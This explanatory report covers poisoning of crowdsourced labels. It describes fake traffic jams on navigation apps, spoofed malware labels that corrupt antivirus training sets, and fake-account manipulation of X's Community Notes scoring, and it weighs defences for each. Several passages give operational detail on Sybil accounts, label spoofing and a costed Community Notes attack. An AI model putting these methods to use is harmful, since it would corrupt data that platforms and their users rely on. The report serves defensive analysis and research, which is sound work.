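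4. An algorithm called SybilRank starts from a few trusted points, such as the WiFi networks of hotels whose locations the operator knows. It calculates where short random walks along the links are likely to end, and adjusts for how many links each account has. Accounts that a walk seldom reaches get low scores, and the operator decides how low a score has to be before an account counts as fake.

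A rough calculation shows why the scores differ. Suppose 10,000 honest drivers have 100,000 links among themselves, and the attacker's one real phone has met 20 of those drivers. Each link has two ends, so a random step from an honest driver leads to the attacker's phone about once in 10,000 times. A ten-step walk reaches it roughly once in 1,000 times. If 1,000 virtual vehicles share that chance, each gets at most one in a million, while an average honest driver gets about one in 10,000.

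The scheme is consistent with Douceur's argument because the trusted WiFi networks act as a small central authority. Fake accounts gain little by vouching for each other, as with the reputation rules that start from a trusted member.

No suitable public data existed, so the team tested the method on a simulated graph of 10,000 honest users and 1,000 virtual vehicles, with ten trusted points. They measured the probability that a random virtual vehicle would rank below a random honest user, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When the attacker used one real phone, the figure stayed above 0.983, even after the phone made 50,000 links. The attacker needed at least 500 accounts with links to honest users to bring the figure down to 0.5. To support 3,000 virtual vehicles and keep the figure below 0.75, the attacker needed 60,000 links spread over 500 such accounts.

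Smaller groups of virtual vehicles behind a single phone were harder to find. The figure was 0.99 for 100 vehicles and 0.90 for 20. With 10,000 honest users, 0.90 means that about 1,000 of them rank below the average virtual vehicle. An operator who wanted to block most of the 20 might have to block hundreds of honest drivers too, and 20 virtual vehicles are more than enough to make a quiet road look jammed.

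The simulation assumed that a few people meet many others and most meet few, as earlier studies of human encounters had found. It used a graph in which 99.9% of honest users were already connected. In practice, new drivers would have no links yet, and some users would not let the app use WiFi. The team suggests temporarily giving their data less weight, which would make the map less accurate where such drivers are common.

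The team's estimate of the attacker's costs is probably too high. They treat 500 linked accounts as 500 phones, but an account in their scheme is only a username and password, and the records build up over months. A phone that used a different account each day could collect records for 60 accounts in two months, so nine phones might replace 500. Douceur made the same point about tests that do not happen at the same time. The operator could slow the attacker by testing each phone only occasionally, but honest newcomers would also wait longer for their first links.

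### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert presented *Google Maps Hacks*, a false traffic jam made with real phones rather than virtual vehicles. He pulled a handcart containing 99 smartphones through Berlin, and the street behind him turned red on Google Maps. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reports that every phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation. The article warns that the stunt might be fake, and it cites no independent test. But Google did not dispute the stunt, and joked that it had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon".

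The cart of 99 phones would have passed most of the checks that Ben Sinai and colleagues proposed for Waze. The phones had real numbers, and their reported positions would have matched the locations of the mobile antennas they used. They could also have exchanged WiFi names with passing drivers to earn genuine links in the proximity graph. The speeds they reported were accurate, but 99 slow phones were mistaken for 99 slow cars.

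Checking whether the traffic was physically possible might have exposed the fake jam. If a car in a queue takes up about seven metres, 99 cars in one lane would stretch for nearly 700 metres, but these phones all fitted in a handcart. A server could count phones that stay together for several minutes as one vehicle, which would also count a bus full of passengers correctly. The cart would then have counted as one slow vehicle, though on an empty street that might still be enough to make traffic look slow.

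Google might also be able to recognise a cart by how it moves, though not by its walking pace alone, because cars in a real jam move that slowly too. Google told 9to5Google that it could already distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries, including India and Indonesia.

Weckert reported that when another vehicle using Google Maps drove past, the street returned to normal on the map. Under the formula for Waze, one car against 99 phones would have had a weight of 1 in 10,000, so Google Maps was evidently combining the data differently. Giving a fast vehicle more weight would make sense, because a slow phone may belong to a pedestrian or someone looking for a parking space, but nobody can drive through a real jam at full speed. But a few fast virtual vehicles could then hide a real jam. Physical-proximity records would be more useful against that attack, since an attacker with real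 phones would have to get them through the jam at speed.

Weckert got the idea after seeing Google Maps apparently react to the crowd at a demonstration in Berlin. If the crowd was the cause, the demonstrators had produced the same false label by accident.

### Looking for impossible traffic

When an operator cannot tell which drivers are fake, it can look for implausible traffic patterns. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) trained a detector that uses only the reported travel time on each road. Detection is difficult because drivers avoiding a falsely reported jam can crowd onto other roads, so some of the unusual delays are real.

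The researchers treat the problem as a game. At each step, the attacker adds false delays to roads and the detector decides whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, while a false alarm incurs a fixed penalty. One program learns to attack the best detectors found so far, another learns to detect the best attacks, and they take turns until neither can gain much by changing its strategy. This prepares the detector for an attacker who knows how it works and keeps the false delays small enough to look normal.

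In a simulation of the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, the detector performed 14% better than the best alternative. On two artificial networks, it performed 4% and 34% better. It is unclear how much delay remained, because the results section says the detector limits the change in travel time "by" 24% to 38%, while the conclusion says "to" 34%. The simulation assumes that a correct alarm immediately stops all the false data. A real operator might have to switch to historical averages and trusted road sensors, and the averages would be misleading if the alarm was false and the jam was real.

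Protecting drivers' privacy can make fake journeys harder to detect. With *local differential privacy*, each phone randomly alters its data before sending it, so the operator never receives the exact journey. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (2025) gives the example of a taxi company that inserts fake journeys to make traffic look congested. Many identical journeys would be easy to spot, so the attack generates different plausible ones that include the chosen stretch of road. When 20% of users were fake, a score based on how often the chosen patterns appeared rose more than fourfold, and simple defences did not work.

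False data may also affect a traffic model after the fake jam has disappeared from the map. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) studies attackers who alter the training data of transport systems to push a model towards a version they have chosen. When the pandemic changed traffic patterns in 2020, Google began to prioritise data from the previous two to four weeks, according to Lau. If it still does, someone who faked a jam at 8 a.m. every weekday for a month might make slow traffic look normal for that road. The app could then send drivers elsewhere on a morning when nobody submitted false data. The attacker would have to outnumber the honest drivers on the road every weekday morning for that month.

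## Malware submissions and mislabelled files

Antivirus software can mislabel a harmless program because it correctly recognises a piece of known malware inside it. Google Maps made a similar error when the 99 phones in Simon Weckert's handcart reported their speeds accurately and the map showed a jam that did not exist. A false malware label can stay in training sets for years, while a false jam leaves the map within half an hour. Other antivirus companies may also copy the label.

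### From an upload to a training label

Researchers building a training set label a file uploaded to VirusTotal as malware if at least a chosen number of the service's 70 or so antivirus engines flag it. Many engines rely on *signatures*, such as a file's digital fingerprint or a stretch of text or code from earlier malware. Engines often give the same file different names, so software reconciles the names and assigns the file to one malware family. The researchers then add harmless files, usually from a moderated source such as Google Play, and train a model to tell the two groups apart.

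There is no standard threshold for how many engines must flag a file before it is labelled malware. *MalFusion* (Shaila G and Faloutsos, 2024) set its threshold at eight, near the middle of the range of two to 15 that earlier work had suggested. A file that six engines flag is therefore labelled malware in some datasets but not in others.

The harmless samples in the training set are fairly well protected because Google vets the apps in its store. But anyone can add a file to the malicious samples if it triggers enough antivirus engines, so the easiest false label to plant is "malicious" on a harmless file.

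### Why 70 engines are not 70 votes

A threshold of eight looks very safe if the engines make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each of 70 engines wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. The chance that eight or more of them flag the same harmless file is

$$\sum_{i=8}^{70}\binom{70}{i}\,0.01^{i}\,0.99^{70-i} \approx 5.4\times10^{-7}$$

or about 1 in 1.8 million. Now suppose that seven engines copy every detection made by an eighth. Whenever that engine makes a mistake, the file gets eight flags at once, so the chance rises to at least 1 in 100. The threshold then offers no more protection than a single engine.

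Some engines share detections because one company licenses another's engine or sells the same engine under two brands. Shaila G and Faloutsos put one set of phrases from malware into a harmless program. Avast and AVG, which belong to the same company, both flagged it, as did Kaspersky and ZoneAlarm, which had licensed Kaspersky's engine. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) followed the daily verdicts of 65 engines on more than 14,000 files for a year and concluded that some groups of engines are so strongly correlated that researchers should not count them as independent.

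Companies can also copy from each other without a licence, since VirusTotal shows everyone's verdicts. To demonstrate this in 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky made 20 harmless files, set its own engine to flag ten of them, and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies' engines were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky had an interest in the result because it was criticising its competitors, and some engines may have reached the wrong verdict independently. But 14 engines copying a false detection would push it past almost any threshold in use.

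In August 2015 Reuters reported a much more serious allegation from two former Kaspersky employees, who said the company had secretly tried for years to make rival products flag harmless files. According to them, Kaspersky staff inserted malicious-looking code into common, legitimate files and submitted the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that rivals would then flag the originals too. Kaspersky denied this and said it had been a victim of such an attack itself. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast told Reuters that someone had tried to cause false detections in their products, but did not say who. The evidence that such attacks happened is therefore much better than the evidence that Kaspersky carried them out.

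### How engines learn from submissions

Shaila G and Faloutsos measured how quickly submitting a file changes what the engines detect. They altered the text inside malware for routers and other connected devices without changing what the malware did. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from about 25 to fewer than three, and every file dropped below their threshold of eight. Two weeks later, about 20 engines flagged the same altered files.

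The quick recovery is good for users, but much of it consisted of memorising text. When the researchers changed the text in a different way, the malware escaped detection again. This reliance on text also lets an attacker make the engines flag harmless files. The researchers took phrases they had invented for the altered malware and put them into a harmless 41-line program that sorts numbers, which no engine had flagged before. On average, about seven engines flagged each of the 70 new versions, and six versions exceeded the threshold. Because the phrases were invented, the engines presumably learned them from the submitted malware, either directly or through another engine.

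The false labels spread over the next year. By the end of it, an average of about 23 engines flagged the harmless programs containing invented phrases, and detections of those containing phrases from real malware had risen from about 23 to about 36. The researchers had expected antivirus companies to clean up such mistakes periodically, but found no sign that they did.

All the harmless files came from one tiny program filled with suspicious text, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens to ordinary software. But it shows that a submitted file can influence verdicts on other files, even though the submitter never supplies a label.

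### The mutated ransomware

Someone may have tried to poison VirusTotal with ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023) reports that researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had appeared on a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. They contained equivalent text, their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all had the same compile time. The researchers found that someone had used a tool to make many mutated versions of one original file. Some of these could not run, but antivirus engines still classified them as the same ransomware.

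MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, includes the episode in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An early version of MITRE's text, hosted by Hack Liberty, credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee with the report. It claims that most of the mutated files would not run and that they poisoned the models used to recognise the family, but it lists no sources. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a third-party copy of the case, does not identify the culprit.

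The case is good evidence of mislabelled files, because a program that cannot run cannot lock anyone's data, but it is weak evidence of poisoning. None of these accounts gives the number of files, names a model that trained on them or reports a measured change in any detector. The person responsible might only have wanted to find out which versions the engines would miss. An attacker could poison a detector with such files by making it associate accidental features of the mutated code with ransomware, and harmless programs that shared those features might then trigger false alarms.

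### Making a harmless app look malicious

Lan and colleagues posted their study of label spoofing in 2025 and published a longer version in a journal in March 2026. To avoid filling a public database with false labels, they uploaded only 160 of their altered Android apps to VirusTotal, each with a known malicious file added. They marked the uploads as experiments and later had VirusTotal delete them.

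All 160 apps triggered detections, from an average of 13 (21%) of the 62 engines available at the time. The paper's introduction gives the average as 20, but the experiment supports 13. An automatic naming tool assigned every app to the family of the added file, so an attacker can also choose which kind of malware the app appears to be.

The team checked that the added file was responsible, since unpacking and rebuilding an app might itself have looked suspicious. They unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 harmless apps without adding anything and submitted them all. No engine flagged any of them.

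Lan and colleagues ran a second test on nine antivirus products for Android phones, keeping them offline so that no samples could reach the companies. Each of the 19,067 altered apps that they managed to install was flagged by at least one product. The paper gives the average detection rate as 2%, but the rate must be at least 11% if one product in nine flagged each app, so the figure probably means two products. Three of the nine products flagged an altered productivity app that none of the corresponding engines on VirusTotal had flagged.

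The engines were arguably right, since the apps did contain a malicious file and a cautious company may prefer to block anything that contains one. The harm comes later, when a researcher trains a model on these labels as if "contains a known malicious file" meant "behaves maliciously".

Common methods for describing Android apps to a model use permissions, code and network addresses, but ignore the folder that held the added file responsible for the false label. The altered app and the original therefore have identical features and differ only in their labels. The model can fit the false label only by treating the app's ordinary features as signs of malware.

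### How much the false labels lowered detection

Lan and colleagues then simulated the effect on five malware detectors, using about 20,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious apps. They trained the detectors on 80% of the apps, tested them on the rest and repeated this ten times with different splits. Three detectors used Drebin, which describes an app by its permissions, calls to Android functions and network addresses. Another used MaMaDroid, which records the order in which an app calls functions, and the last used MalScan, which analyses how an app's functions call one another.

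A detector gives each app a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. The following table shows the percentage of malware each detector caught when it raised a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless apps.

| Detector | No false labels | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (Drebin) | 54.9 | 43.3 | 14.7 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Linear classifier (Drebin) | 60.1 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 39.7 | 23.4 |
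| Boosted decision trees (Drebin) | 85.2 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 71.8 |
| Random forest (MaMaDroid) | 60.0 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 50.1 | 40.8 |
| Random forest (MalScan) | 67.8 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

The paper describes the percentages at the top as shares of the harmless training apps, but its counts show they are shares of the whole training set. The 1% column represents 328 apps, about 2% of the harmless ones.

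With 1% false labels, the neural network's detection rate fell by 11.6 points, or about a fifth. The other four detectors lost between 1.3 and 3.6 points, so the introduction's claim that 1% poisoning can reduce performance by 15% is a poor guide to the effect on most detectors. Even the neural network's drop is uncertain, because its detection rate had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across the ten splits, both with and without the false labels. With 10% false labels, the neural network was clearly almost useless.

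The strict setting explains much of the instability. Each test set contained about 4,150 harmless apps, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows only about four of them to score above the detector's threshold. If false labels raise the scores of a few more, the operator has to raise the threshold, and the detector misses all the malware that scores below it. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 41 harmless apps can exceed the threshold, so a few unusual ones matter much less. At that setting, no detector lost more than two points when 1% of the labels were false.

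The choice of model also made a large difference. When the team adjusted the detectors to catch 95% of malware, the boosted trees wrongly flagged 0.6% of harmless apps after training on clean data and 1.4% after training on data with 10% false labels. The neural network's rate rose from 2.1% to 11.1%, so an app store using the network trained on false labels would wrongly block about one harmless app in nine.

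### Five copies of one app

In their targeted attack, Lan and colleagues added slightly different copies of TikTok to the training set, all labelled "malicious", and tested whether the detector would then flag the original. They simulated the copies as lists of features and did not build or upload real ones.

Five copies were usually enough to get the genuine TikTok flagged. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, four of the five detectors flagged it in every run. The paper's text says that all three Drebin detectors did so, but its results show that one of them, the neural network, flagged it in only 80% of runs. Overall detection barely changed at this setting.

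The stricter setting, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, protected some detectors. The linear classifier never flagged TikTok, even after training on 1,000 false copies. The boosted trees never flagged it with five copies, but did so in half the runs with 50 and in all of them with 500. The neural network flagged it in 20% to 60% of runs, and the rate did not rise steadily with the number of copies. The setting barely protected the two random forests, which flagged TikTok in 80% to 90% of runs with only five copies.

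However, a strict threshold catches less malware. Lowering the linear classifier's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% cut the share of malware it caught from 92.5% to 57%. The operator would protect TikTok from a false label but let through more than a third of the malware the detector could have caught.

The experiment also assumes that all the false copies reach the training set. Researchers rarely use everything on VirusTotal, and the dataset in this study contained only 100 to 114 files from each malware family. If a family had 10,000 files and a researcher picked 100 at random, an attacker would need to upload about 500 copies to get five into the dataset. The attacker would need fewer copies in a small family, where the researcher might use nearly every file. The experiment targeted only TikTok, so it is unclear how many copies an attack on another app would need.

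### Why comparing neighbours did not help much

Lan and colleagues tested a defence called Deep k-NN, where k-NN stands for "k nearest neighbours". It compares each training example's label with the labels of the k most similar examples. If a file labelled "malicious" is most similar to files labelled "harmless", its label is probably wrong, so the defence removes the file.

This defence should work well against false labels scattered at random, because most of the neighbours would have correct labels. In the indiscriminate attack, with 10% false labels, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and k = 11, it raised the neural network's detection rate by 20 points. But it lowered the boosted trees' detection rate by 20 points under the same conditions, perhaps because it also removed correctly labelled examples that were important for training.

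In the TikTok attack, with 100 false copies in the training set, the 11 files most similar to any copy were probably other copies with the same false label. The defence therefore classed each copy as normal. With the defence in place, every detector still flagged the genuine TikTok in at least 90% of runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For the neural network, the figure rose from 70% without the defence to 100% with it.

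If the defence requires each file to agree with most of its 11 nearest neighbours, seven false copies can protect one another, because each has six others nearby. Five copies are too few if the remaining neighbours are honest. The defence might stop the version of the attack that uses the fewest copies, but the team tested it only against 100.

At the stricter setting, the defence stopped some detectors from flagging TikTok, but it also sharply lowered their detection rates. Without the defence, the boosted trees flagged TikTok in 80% of runs. With k = 11, they flagged it in none, but their detection rate fell from 86.8% to 69.3%. With k = 3, the attack's success rate against the MalScan-based detector fell from 100% to zero, and the detection rate fell from 62.6% to 15.2%.

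The defence did almost as much damage when there was no attack, lowering the MalScan detector's detection rate on clean data from 66.8% to 18.5%. Some correctly labelled apps are unlike their neighbours, such as a harmless app that needs many permissions or the first example of a new kind of malware. If the defence deletes these, the model presumably loses examples it needs to learn the boundary between malware and harmless apps.

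### Malware with a harmless label

An attacker may instead want real malware to enter the training set labelled as harmless. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, measured how much damage this could do. They used automatic tools to modify Windows malware so that it still worked but looked harmless to EMBER, a widely used malware classifier. They published a dataset of 44,347 files sorted by family and 33,596 sorted by type. EMBER missed 98.35% of the first group and 92.2% of the second, although it had already missed many of the files before they were modified.

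They then retrained a classifier with some of the modified malware wrongly labelled as harmless. False labels on only 0.5% of the family-sorted training data raised the share of malware that evaded the classifier from 26.1% to 92.8%, but 1% false labels barely affected most of the Android detectors. One likely reason is that the modified files have something in common. If the tools leave similar traces in every file, a few false labels can teach the classifier to associate those traces with harmless files, whereas false labels on randomly chosen apps don't teach it a consistent pattern.

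Getting the false labels accepted would be harder for a real attacker, who would have to fool the engines first, than for the researchers, who assigned the labels directly. Košťál and Jureček reviewed earlier tests of such evasion and found very mixed results. One tool fooled commercial engines only 2.31% of the time on average. Another reduced the average number of detections on VirusTotal from about 47 to 35, still far above any normal threshold. But a third evaded two leading commercial products more than 92% of the time.

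Engines also miss some malware when no attacker is trying to poison a dataset. Košťál and Jureček mention that EMBER2024, a newer collection of 3.2 million labelled files, comes with an extra test set of 6,315 malicious files that every engine on VirusTotal missed at first. A researcher who downloaded the verdicts on the first day and treated files with no detections as harmless would have mislabelled them all.

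### Waiting before accepting a label

The obvious remedy for those 6,315 files is to wait until the engines have caught up. In tests by Shaila G and Faloutsos, the engines detected almost all the malware they had initially missed within two weeks. However, waiting that long also delays a detector's training on new threats by two weeks.

Waiting for later verdicts helps when they come from better analysis, but it makes false alarms worse when they come from copying or memorised text. At the first count, only six of the 70 harmless programs with invented phrases exceeded the threshold of eight engines. A year later the programs averaged about 23 detections, so a researcher who had waited would probably have labelled nearly all of them malicious.

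Keeping the history of each file's verdicts might help researchers distinguish copied verdicts from independent ones. If one engine flags a file and 14 others follow within days, the others may have copied it. But new malware often produces the same pattern, because one company discovers it and the others then add their own detections. Researchers can use the timing to choose which files to examine, but not to determine the correct label.

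### Giving less weight to engines that copy

A researcher could group antivirus engines that usually agree and count each group as one vote. This would have limited the effect of Kaspersky's demonstration, since Kaspersky and the companies that copied it would have shared a single vote. The researcher would need to update the groups regularly, because companies change suppliers and buy one another.

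Giving more weight to the most accurate engines is risky. Shaila G and Faloutsos found that the engines that caught the most malware were also more likely to flag harmless programs containing suspicious text. Each of the top engines flagged at least 20% of the harmless programs that contained phrases from real malware. The Dawid-Skene model estimates error rates on harmless files separately, but its estimates would reflect this weakness only if the data included enough correctly labelled harmless files of this kind.

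Neither method does much against label spoofing. The 13 engines that flagged an altered app could all have correctly recognised the added file independently, so discounting copied votes would leave many votes in place.

### Running the file

An analyst can also run the file in an isolated environment and watch what it does. A harmless app that contains a malicious file but never runs it should behave like the original app, and a mutated ransomware sample that doesn't start should do nothing. This check addresses the mistake because it tests behaviour instead of recognising fragments.

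Running files to observe their behaviour is slow for large collections, and some malware hides its harmful behaviour when it detects a test. An uneventful run therefore doesn't prove that a file is safe. Some harmless apps also check whether they have been altered. Lan and colleagues point out that such an app may behave differently after tampering, which could make a spoofed copy look suspicious for reasons unrelated to malware.

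An easier improvement would be to train the model on more of each file. Lan and colleagues suggest including resource files, such as images and layouts. The model might then associate the "malicious" label with the added file instead of with TikTok's ordinary code. An attacker could respond by looking for another part that the model doesn't use.

### Checking where a file came from

Android developers sign their apps digitally, and altering an app invalidates the signature. An antivirus company could keep a list of genuine signatures and refuse to flag the apps that carry them. This would protect the real TikTok even if a poisoned model had learned to flag it, but it would cover only developers the company already knows. The company still could not assume that an altered copy is harmless, because criminals also hide malware in altered copies of popular apps.

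Information about the submitter can reveal a campaign. VirusTotal (2025) describes how researchers at the security company Acronis investigated attacks in Colombia by searching file contents and filtering for files submitted from that country. A similar search could show that hundreds of similar files arrived from one place in one afternoon. A careful attacker could spread the submissions over several weeks and countries, but the files might still look alike. McAfee's researchers had evidence from the files as well as the sudden rise in reports, because the mutated samples shared a compile time and most of their code.

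A researcher building a dataset could group near-identical files and limit how many examples each group contributes. If 100 copies of TikTok counted as one, an attacker would gain little by making more. But the remaining copy could still have a false label, and a strict limit would also discard genuine examples of malware that exists in many similar versions.

Lan and colleagues suggest looking for files with almost the same features but conflicting labels. False copies of TikTok would stand out if the dataset also contained the genuine app with the label "harmless". An altered copy containing real malware would stand out too, so somebody would have to examine both files. It may be feasible to check these conflicts by hand, although checking every file on VirusTotal that way is impossible.

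## Community Notes and agreement across opposing groups

People who share a political outlook tend to approve of the same claims, so a majority vote on a disputed post may only show which side has more voters. Community Notes on X therefore uses bridging, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. This makes it harder for one side to impose its view, but an attacker can fake the agreement with accounts that appear to be on both sides.

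### From a proposed note to a public one

Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) explains that a new note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and that only contributors can see it. X shows the note to everyone if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful. The label "helpful" therefore records agreement among contributors rather than an expert's judgement that the note is true.

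Twitter launched the system in January 2021 as Birdwatch, with a simpler rule that 84% of a note's ratings had to be "helpful" (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, *Birdwatch*, 2022). If two honest people had rated a false note "Not Helpful", an attacker could have outvoted them with 11 fake accounts. Researchers pointed out that coordinated groups could abuse this rule, and Twitter replaced it with the bridging formula. In surveys, people of different political affiliations were more likely to find the notes selected by the new formula helpful.

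### How the formula separates quality from viewpoint

The formula predicts how contributor u will rate note n, where 1 means "Helpful", 0.5 "Somewhat Helpful" and 0 "Not Helpful":

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- μ is the general tendency of all contributors to rate notes as helpful.
- $i_u$ is how lenient this contributor is compared with others.
- $i_n$ is the note's score, meaning the support that leniency and viewpoint do not explain.
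- $f_u$ is the contributor's viewpoint, a positive or negative number.
- $f_n$ is the note's viewpoint. If it has the same sign as $f_u$, the product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating.

The algorithm estimates all five quantities from the ratings alone, without information about which contributors are conservative or progressive. It gives two contributors opposite viewpoints if they tend to rate the same notes differently. X normally shows a note if $i_n$ exceeds 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition, that $f_n$ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

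The algorithm looks for values that come close to the actual ratings, but it also adds a penalty for large values. For a note with an average number of ratings, and with the other quantities held fixed, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_u (y_u - i_n - f_u f_n)^2 + 0.15\,i_n^2 + 0.03\,f_n^2$$

where N is the number of ratings and $y_u$ is a contributor's rating minus μ and $i_u$. The penalty on the note's score is five times the penalty on its viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes support to viewpoint where it can.

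Suppose a note about taxes has 70 ratings, roughly the average on X. Half of the possible raters have a viewpoint of +0.5 and half have a viewpoint of −0.5. Both μ and $i_u$ are 0.17, so a "Helpful" rating leaves 0.66 for the note's score and viewpoint to explain, and a "Not Helpful" rating leaves −0.34. The table shows the formula's results for three patterns of support.

| Ratings | Score $i_n$ | Viewpoint $f_n$ | Shown? |
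|---|---|---|---|
| 70 from +0.5, all "Helpful" | 0.28 | 0.69 | No |
| 35 from +0.5 "Helpful", 35 from −0.5 "Not Helpful" | 0.14 | 0.89 | No |
| 35 from each side, all "Helpful" | 0.57 | 0 | Yes |

In the first row, a score of 0.66 and a viewpoint of zero would match the ratings perfectly, but the penalty would be 0.15 × 0.66² = 0.065. Splitting the support between the two terms reduces the total loss to 0.027, so much of the support goes into the viewpoint term. In the third row, the support comes equally from both sides, so viewpoint can't explain it and all of it goes into the score.

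Very little support from the other side can change the result. If four contributors with a viewpoint of −0.4 also rate the first note "Helpful", its score rises from 0.28 to 0.42 and its viewpoint falls to 0.39, so it meets both conditions. If the four are honest, this is how bridging should work, because they have endorsed a note that their own side would normally reject. But the formula gives the same result if one attacker controls all four accounts.

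### How to fake agreement

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, worked out how an attacker could acquire such accounts. The attack has two phases:

1. Each account gets a target viewpoint and rates other people's notes as someone with that viewpoint would. The algorithm then places the accounts on different sides.
2. All the accounts rate the target note "Helpful", and the algorithm treats their ratings as agreement between opponents.

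In the first phase, the attacker needs to know the values of $i_n$ and $f_n$ that the algorithm will assign to each note. X publishes its code and ratings, but with a 48-hour delay, so the attacker has to predict these values for newer notes. Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this from the note's text alone, and its predictions were accurate enough for the attack.

The account then puts its target viewpoint into the formula and chooses the rating closest to the result. Suppose a note has a predicted score of 0.2 and a predicted viewpoint of 0.8. The formula gives 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.2 + 0.32 = 0.86 for an account with a target of +0.4, so that account rates the note "Helpful". An account with a target of −0.4 gets 0.22 and rates it "Not Helpful". After rating many notes this way, the two accounts look like political opponents.

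The team simulated 100 of these accounts on X's data up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Each account rated 100 randomly chosen notes and aimed for a different viewpoint score between −0.5 and +0.5. The algorithm placed them between −0.4 and +0.4, a range wide enough to imitate disagreement.

In the second phase, the team calculated how many added ratings each note would need to cross the 0.40 threshold. A program repeatedly added the rating that would raise the note's score most, then recalculated the score. The team included only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. The next table gives the percentage of notes that crossed the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings, for each limit on the range of the accounts' viewpoints.

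| Notes with an original score below | Viewpoints −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2 | 31.6 |

The paper's main estimate, that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could cross the threshold, assumes viewpoints as extreme as −1 or 1. Some real contributors have such viewpoints, but the simulated accounts never reached them. Within the range the simulated accounts did reach, the figure is 7.0%. The attack did not depend on placing the accounts precisely. When the team moved each viewpoint randomly by up to 0.15, 99% of notes needed at most one more rating.

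A true note can score badly if one side dislikes it, so the results show how easily an attacker could fake agreement, not how many false notes could appear. An attacker with fewer than ten ratings could not fake agreement on notes that both sides had clearly rejected (those with scores below −0.05).

### When a "Not Helpful" rating raises the score

Selvam and colleagues also found that rating a note "Not Helpful" can raise its score. The reason can be seen on a graph with contributors' viewpoints on the horizontal axis and their ratings, minus μ and $i_u$, on the vertical axis. The algorithm scores a note by fitting a straight line to these points. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at a viewpoint of zero is the note's score.

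In the one-sided example, all 70 points are at +0.5 and the score is 0.28. If a contributor at +1, further out on the same side, rates the note "Not Helpful", this low point pulls down the right-hand end of the line. The other 70 points hold the line in place at +0.5, so it pivots there and its height at zero, which is the score, rises to 0.33. A "Helpful" rating from the same contributor would have raised the score only to 0.29. Three such "Not Helpful" ratings would raise the score to 0.41, enough for X to show the note.

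Under the formula, the rejection counts as evidence that the note is less partisan than it seemed, since someone with an even stronger viewpoint disliked it. This effect is rare because the earlier raters must have similar viewpoints and the new rater must have a more extreme one in the same direction. Selvam and colleagues consider it undesirable for a rejection to raise a helpfulness score. The effect could also confuse an operator looking for attackers among the people who praised a bad note.

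### What the attack would cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

$$C = c_m + n_v n_a c_a + n_v c_v$$

Here $c_m$ is the cost of training the model that predicts scores, which is close to zero. The number of ratings needed is $n_v$, and $n_a$ is the number of accounts needed to get one rating counted. Keeping an account costs $c_a$, about $3 a month for a prepaid phone number, because X requires a verified number. Submitting a rating costs $c_v$, about $0.05 for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. With ten ratings and one account for each, the total is

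$$\$0 + 10 \times 1 \times \$3 + 10 \times \$0.05 = \$30.50$$

This leaves out building the accounts' rating histories. In the simulation, each account rated 100 notes first, so ten accounts would have to submit 1,000 extra ratings, which would cost another $50. The accounts also have to be at least six months old, so an attacker without any would have to plan ahead. But attacking a second note in the same month would cost only another $0.50, as long as X didn't notice that the same accounts kept appearing together.

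Phone numbers account for nearly all of the $30.50, so the most effective defence is to increase the number of accounts an attacker needs. X could do this by counting only a random sample of contributors for each note, a form of random assignment. If the sample included 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to have ten in the sample on average, and the phone numbers would cost $3,000 a month instead of $30. Fewer than ten of the 1,000 accounts would be sampled nearly half the time, so a cautious attacker would need more.

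Other ways to make manipulation harder would also affect honest contributors. Stricter identity checks would exclude some of them, and a CAPTCHA on each rating would slow everyone down. If the algorithm used more than one dimension to describe viewpoints, it could reward agreement between people who differ in their taste for humour instead of their politics.

### Safeguards outside the formula

X lets everyone rate any note, but it also asks some contributors for ratings through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. It does not rely on the requested ratings alone, because ignoring 99% of contributors would delay useful notes. Instead, X calculates one score from all ratings and another from only the requested ones, and does not show the note if the two differ too much. An attacker therefore has to influence both scores, and cannot choose which accounts X asks.

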